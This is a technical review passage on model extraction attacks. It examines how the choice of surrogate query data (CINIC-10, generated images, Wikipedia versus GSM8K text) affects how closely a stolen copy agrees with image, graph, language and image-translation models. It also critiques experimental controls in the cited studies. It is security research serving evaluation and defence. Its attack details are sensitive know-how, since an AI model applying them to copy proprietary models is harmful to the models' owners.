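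Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits how often a copy agrees with it. A copy that gets every image right agrees with its target exactly as often as the target is right, so a copy that learns the task but not the target's mistakes should have an agreement rate close to the target's accuracy. The limit isn't strict, since one ResNet-34 copy agreed with SimpleNet on 91.95% of the test images, slightly more than SimpleNet's accuracy.

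### CIFAR-10 images inside CINIC-10

CINIC-10 contains all of CIFAR-10. In *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) combined CIFAR-10's 60,000 images with 210,000 ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size. They split the collection into three parts of 90,000 images, each with 20,000 from CIFAR-10. Oliynyk and colleagues do not state which part they sampled or whether they removed the CIFAR-10 images. If they drew 45,000 images at random and removed none, about 10,000 came from CIFAR-10.

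This could account for the entire CINIC-10 result. With all three targets, 10,000 CIFAR-10 images alone gave higher agreement than the full CINIC-10 sample (92.3% compared with 91.8% for the pretrained target). The gap for the ImageNet photographs alone might therefore be much larger than 3.7 points. If the sample came from the test part of CINIC-10, which contains all of CIFAR-10's test images, about 5,000 of the queries would be images on which the researchers later tested the copy.

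CINIC-10's overlap with CIFAR-10 is easy to avoid because the file names identify the CIFAR-10 images. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) used only the ImageNet part of CINIC-10 to create a mismatch with a CIFAR-10 target. Its attack trains models to imitate the target, then uses them to work out which records were in the target's training data. The mismatch made the attack noticeably less effective. The paper didn't measure agreement with the target, so its results can't be used to correct the gap.

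### Harder and simpler surrogate data

Oliynyk and colleagues attribute CINIC-10's advantage over the generated images to its greater difficulty. They count CINIC-10 as harder than CIFAR-10 because copies trained on CINIC-10 made more errors on new CINIC-10 images than on the CIFAR-10 test set. They count the generated images as simpler than CIFAR-10 because copies trained on them did far better on new generated images than on the CIFAR-10 test set. They conclude that surrogate data should be at least as complex as the target's training data. This is plausible, since a copy that can recognise a half-hidden cat can presumably recognise one in plain view, but the reverse may not be true.

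CINIC-10's ImageNet photographs are less tidy than CIFAR-10's. Darlow and colleagues note that the object is not always cropped and centred, and that the deer class includes some cows and goats. Such doubtful labels make a dataset look harder without affecting an attacker who trains on the target's replies. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the copies also agreed with the target less often on new CINIC-10 images than on CIFAR-10 test images.

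But the two datasets differ in source and variety as well as difficulty. One consists of photographs, possibly including thousands of the target's own training images, while the other is synthetic and much less varied. Cats, dogs, deer and trucks had just one prompt each, and the researchers had to add prompts for bird species and horse colours because the generator kept producing similar pictures. They also told the generator to avoid cropped or partial views, blurred backgrounds and greyscale pictures, all of which the copy might encounter in real photographs.

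When the researchers used active learning to choose 10,000 of the 45,000 generated images, the copy agreed with the pretrained target on 75.6% of test images, compared with 74.0% when it used all of them. Many of the images were probably redundant, so low variety could explain the poor results as well as low difficulty does. Difficulty alone is also not enough to make queries useful, because random noise is very hard to classify and had usually made poor queries for CIFAR-10 targets.

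The study used only two alternative datasets, too few to separate these explanations. Both show the same ten kinds of object as CIFAR-10, so the study doesn't test unrelated images. Oliynyk and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion needs further investigation for such images.

### Pretraining and the size of the gap

The two ResNet-34 targets have the same architecture and differ in whether they started from ImageNet weights. The table compares how well two kinds of copy agreed with them after 45,000 queries:

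| Copy | Surrogate dataset | Agreement with from-scratch target | Agreement with pretrained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10 | 91.41% | 90.33% |
| SimpleNet, from scratch | CINIC-10 | 85.98% | 81.73% |
| SimpleNet, from scratch | Generated images | 68.34% | 51.01% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | CIFAR-10 | 93.50% | 96.84% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | CINIC-10 | 90.26% | 93.25% |
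| ResNet-34, pretrained | Generated images | 77.44% | 76.38% |

The SimpleNet copies agreed less with the pretrained target than with the from-scratch target, by 1.1 points with CIFAR-10 queries, 4.3 with CINIC-10 and 17.3 with generated images. Pretraining the target therefore mattered most when the surrogate data was poor. With generated images, the mismatch gap ranged from 16.1 points for a pretrained copy of the from-scratch target to 39.3 for a from-scratch copy of the pretrained target, although the budget, the replies and the test images were the same.

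The targets' labels may explain part of this. The pretrained target assigned 96.8% of new generated images to the class named in the prompt, compared with 91.4% for the from-scratch ResNet-34. An attacker learns nothing new from a label that matches the prompt. The less accurate target's labels differed from the prompts more often, so they revealed more about its decision boundaries. A useful control would be to train a copy on the generated images with the prompted classes as labels, without querying the target.

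Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to train the copy the way the owner trained the target, either both from scratch or both from pretrained weights. But even when the target was trained from scratch, the pretrained ResNet-34 copies agreed with it more than the SimpleNet copies did. The results show that copying a pretrained target is harder for a SimpleNet trained from scratch, but not that an attacker should ever give up pretraining. They also don't separate the effect of pretraining the copy from the effect of its architecture, because no copy was a ResNet trained from scratch.

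Pretraining probably also helps explain how the study reached agreement of 75.6% to 78.6% with only 10,000 generated images and active learning. Earlier attacks without real data typically needed millions of queries. Without active learning, pretrained ResNet-18 copies reached 71% to 73% with the same number of images, while SimpleNet copies trained from scratch reached only 38% to 49%. The ImageNet weights and the image generator both come from training on large collections of real pictures, so the attacker needs fewer queries partly because others have already collected that data.

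### The attacker's own validation set

An attacker can hold back some surrogate images as a validation set, then use them to estimate the copy's quality and choose training settings. Oliynyk and colleagues did this with 5,000 images from each dataset. It is a more realistic procedure than choosing settings by their results on the real test set, but the estimates were badly wrong. The table shows ResNet-18 copies of the pretrained target after 45,000 queries:

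| Surrogate dataset | Accuracy, validation set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 test | Agreement, validation set | Agreement, CIFAR-10 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 77.50% | 91.44% | 83.48% | 91.76% |
| Generated images | 97.74% | 73.81% | 97.50% | 74.00% |

An attacker who trusted the validation scores would choose the worse copy. They could also wrongly conclude that more queries were helping. As the number of generated images increased from 5,000 to 20,000, validation accuracy rose from 96.9% to 97.6%, while accuracy on the real test fell from 72.0% to 69.0%.

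The bound from distillation shows how much the task and surrogate distributions must differ. For the generated images, disagreement was about 2.5% on the validation set and 26% on the test set. C, the largest ratio of an input's probability in the task data to its probability in the surrogate data, must therefore be at least about 10. This means some kinds of image are at least about ten times as common in CIFAR-10 as among the generated images. An attacker without task images can't calculate this minimum.

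Measuring agreement on a validation set also takes queries. In their review of 47 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues say that validation images labelled by the target should ideally count towards the query budget. By that rule, an attack reported at 1,000 queries would have used 6,000 if the attacker also had the target label all 5,000 validation images.

### Agreement on the task and elsewhere

Even a real test set can miss parts of the target's behaviour. Suppose a decision tree for loan applications has a special rule for applicants over 90, and one test case in a thousand falls under it. A copy that gets the rule completely wrong can still agree with the tree on 99.9% of the test set. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions, notes this weakness and describes a complementary test on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. Tramèr and colleagues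 used both kinds of test in 2016.

*StolenLoRA* (2025) studied image classifiers built with LoRA, which adapts a large pretrained model by training a small set of extra weights. It hypothesized that even a perfect copy would match the target on its task but not necessarily on other images. The experiment trained a copy on the target's own training data, then compared the two models' losses on test images and on images from CC3M, a general web collection. The paper takes the result as a reason to query with in-distribution data, but the comparison alone doesn't justify this, because it doesn't show whether an attacker can learn the task from the target's replies to other images.

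Copies can also differ within the task. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* studied this by making many variants of each copy, switching off a random 1% to 10% of its units each time. For the image and tabular models, it used 5,000 variants at each rate. It measured two quantities:

- discrepancy: the largest share of inputs on which any single variant disagrees with the reference copy;
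- ambiguity: the share of inputs on which at least one variant disagrees with it.

For a chest X-ray classifier, agreement with the target stayed near 96%, and no variant differed from the reference copy on more than 4.35% of inputs. But ambiguity rose from about 30% to over 70% as the researchers switched off more units. For a text classifier, agreement stayed above 92% while ambiguity rose from about 15% to 77% or more, depending on the attack.

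The ambiguity figures are less alarming than they sound. With M variants, ambiguity can be up to M times the discrepancy, so 5,000 variants that each differ on only 0.02% of inputs could together make every input ambiguous. In one of the tabular tasks, ambiguity reached 100% while discrepancy was close to zero. An attacker normally uses one copy, so discrepancy is more relevant. In a task of predicting income, discrepancy was 8% to 10% even when the researchers switched off few units. The variants were also made by slightly changing one copy, not by running separate attacks, so they show only some of the ways copies could differ.

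The study also found that variants with high agreement differed in how unequally they treated white and Black people, especially when predicting income and employment. Average agreement can easily hide such differences. If a copy agrees with its target on 97% of inputs from nine-tenths of the population and 77% of inputs from the rest, overall agreement is still 95%. Mismatched queries might leave even more room for copies to differ, but the study tested only queries from the target's own dataset.

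### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To measure the effect of the surrogate dataset, an experiment has to change the query images and leave everything else alone. The most important things to keep the same are:

- the query budget, including any queries used for validation or for choosing images;
- the kind of reply, since posteriors help more with some surrogate datasets than with others;
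- the target and its pretraining, and the copy's architecture and starting weights;
- the test set, which should contain no images from the queries.

In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues found that only 7 of 47 papers on extraction attacks stated whether the target started from pretrained weights, and 18 stated this for the copy. They also advise researchers to check the surrogate data for overlap with the target's training or test images, and to leave a standard test set unmodified. By these standards, the comparison with earlier work in *Attackers Can Do Better* is weak evidence that its attacks are better, because it compares results on different targets, often without matching the pretraining.

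Even a well-controlled experiment needs more than one query budget, because the gap between datasets can shrink or grow with more queries. *SoK* recommends plotting agreement against the number of queries. The best architecture for the copy can also depend on the dataset. With 1,000 or 5,000 generated images, ResNet-18 made better copies than the larger ResNet-34, but with CINIC-10 images and the pretrained target, ResNet-34 was better at every budget. A comparison with one fixed architecture may therefore favour one of the datasets, so it is safer to test several architectures.

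Results can also vary between runs of the same attack, as *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) shows for models that classify the nodes of a network. In the first three runs of one data-free attack with 13,752 queries, agreement averaged 28.4%, and each copy assigned every node to a single class. In ten new runs, agreement averaged 44.1%, and six copies failed in the same way. A researcher who tested each surrogate dataset with only one run could mistake a failed run for an effect of the data.

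### Graphs, language models and image translation

*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) measured the mismatch directly. Its target was a graph classifier trained on the NCI109 dataset, and the attackers used surrogate data from NCI109, NCI1 or AIDS, which are also graph datasets. The measure was the maximum mean discrepancy. It turns each input x into features φ(x) and compares the averages for two distributions P and Q:

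MMD = ‖ E_P[φ(x)] − E_Q[φ(x)] ‖

The distance from NCI109 was 0.016 for NCI1 and 0.343 for AIDS, and extraction got worse as the distance grew. An attack that also used explanations of the target's predictions was more robust to the shift than one that didn't. But three datasets are too few to establish a general relationship, and a distance that is the same in both directions can't explain the asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

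For language models, *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) changed the text used as queries while keeping the training objective the same. The target was a small model trained on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Although the copy received the target's complete scores for every possible next word, it reached only 15.3% on the paper's measure of recovered ability when the queries were Wikipedia text, compared with 56.5% when they were GSM8K problems.

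The kind of reply also mattered. With GSM8K problems, a copy trained on the target's written solutions regained 96.1%, while one trained only on its scores for the most likely next words regained 11.8%. The paper also reports that a copy can closely match the target's probabilities on general text without gaining much of its mathematical ability, and can improve at mathematics while matching those probabilities poorly. Agreement on Wikipedia text would therefore be a poor test of whether someone had copied the target's mathematical ability.

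Image translation models return a picture instead of a label. They might turn horses into zebras, photographs into paintings in the style of Van Gogh, or small pictures into sharper ones. Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Model Extraction Attacks in GAN-Based Image Translation via Domain Shift Mitigation*, studied copies of such models made with public images. They define two errors, where d is a distance between images or sets of images and Y is the kind of picture the target should produce:

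capability error = average of d(g(x), Y)

fidelity error = average of d(g(x), f(x))

These measures correspond to accuracy and agreement, except that lower is better. Given an unfamiliar horse photograph, the target may return something that isn't a convincing zebra. Mi and colleagues treat such outputs as noise that harms the copy's training. That is true for an attacker who wants good zebras, but an attacker who wants to reproduce the target can treat the same outputs as correct examples of its behaviour.

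Mi and colleagues left the queries alone and changed the training in two ways. First, they added a penalty for differences between the copy's and the target's outputs in fine detail, where image generators tend to be least reliable. Second, they used sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights w whose loss L stays low when the weights change slightly:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

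At each step, the method first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and uses that gradient to update the original weights. If the gradient is (3, 4) and ρ is 0.1, the first move is (0.06, 0.08). Each step needs two gradient calculations instead of one.

A simple case shows why a flat minimum could help with mismatched data. Suppose training on the surrogate images gives weights at a distance δ from the best weights for the task, and the task loss rises as a·δ² around its minimum. A flatter minimum has a smaller a, so the same distance raises the loss less. This assumes that a minimum that is flat on the surrogate images is also flat on the task.

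Mi and colleagues report that their attack beat the baseline by a large margin on every measure, for both style transfer and sharpening. Better training can therefore produce a better copy from the same mismatched images, as it did for encoders. But flatter minima and closer attention to detail could also improve a copy trained on in-distribution images. These changes narrow the gap between the two copies only if they help the one trained on mismatched images more.
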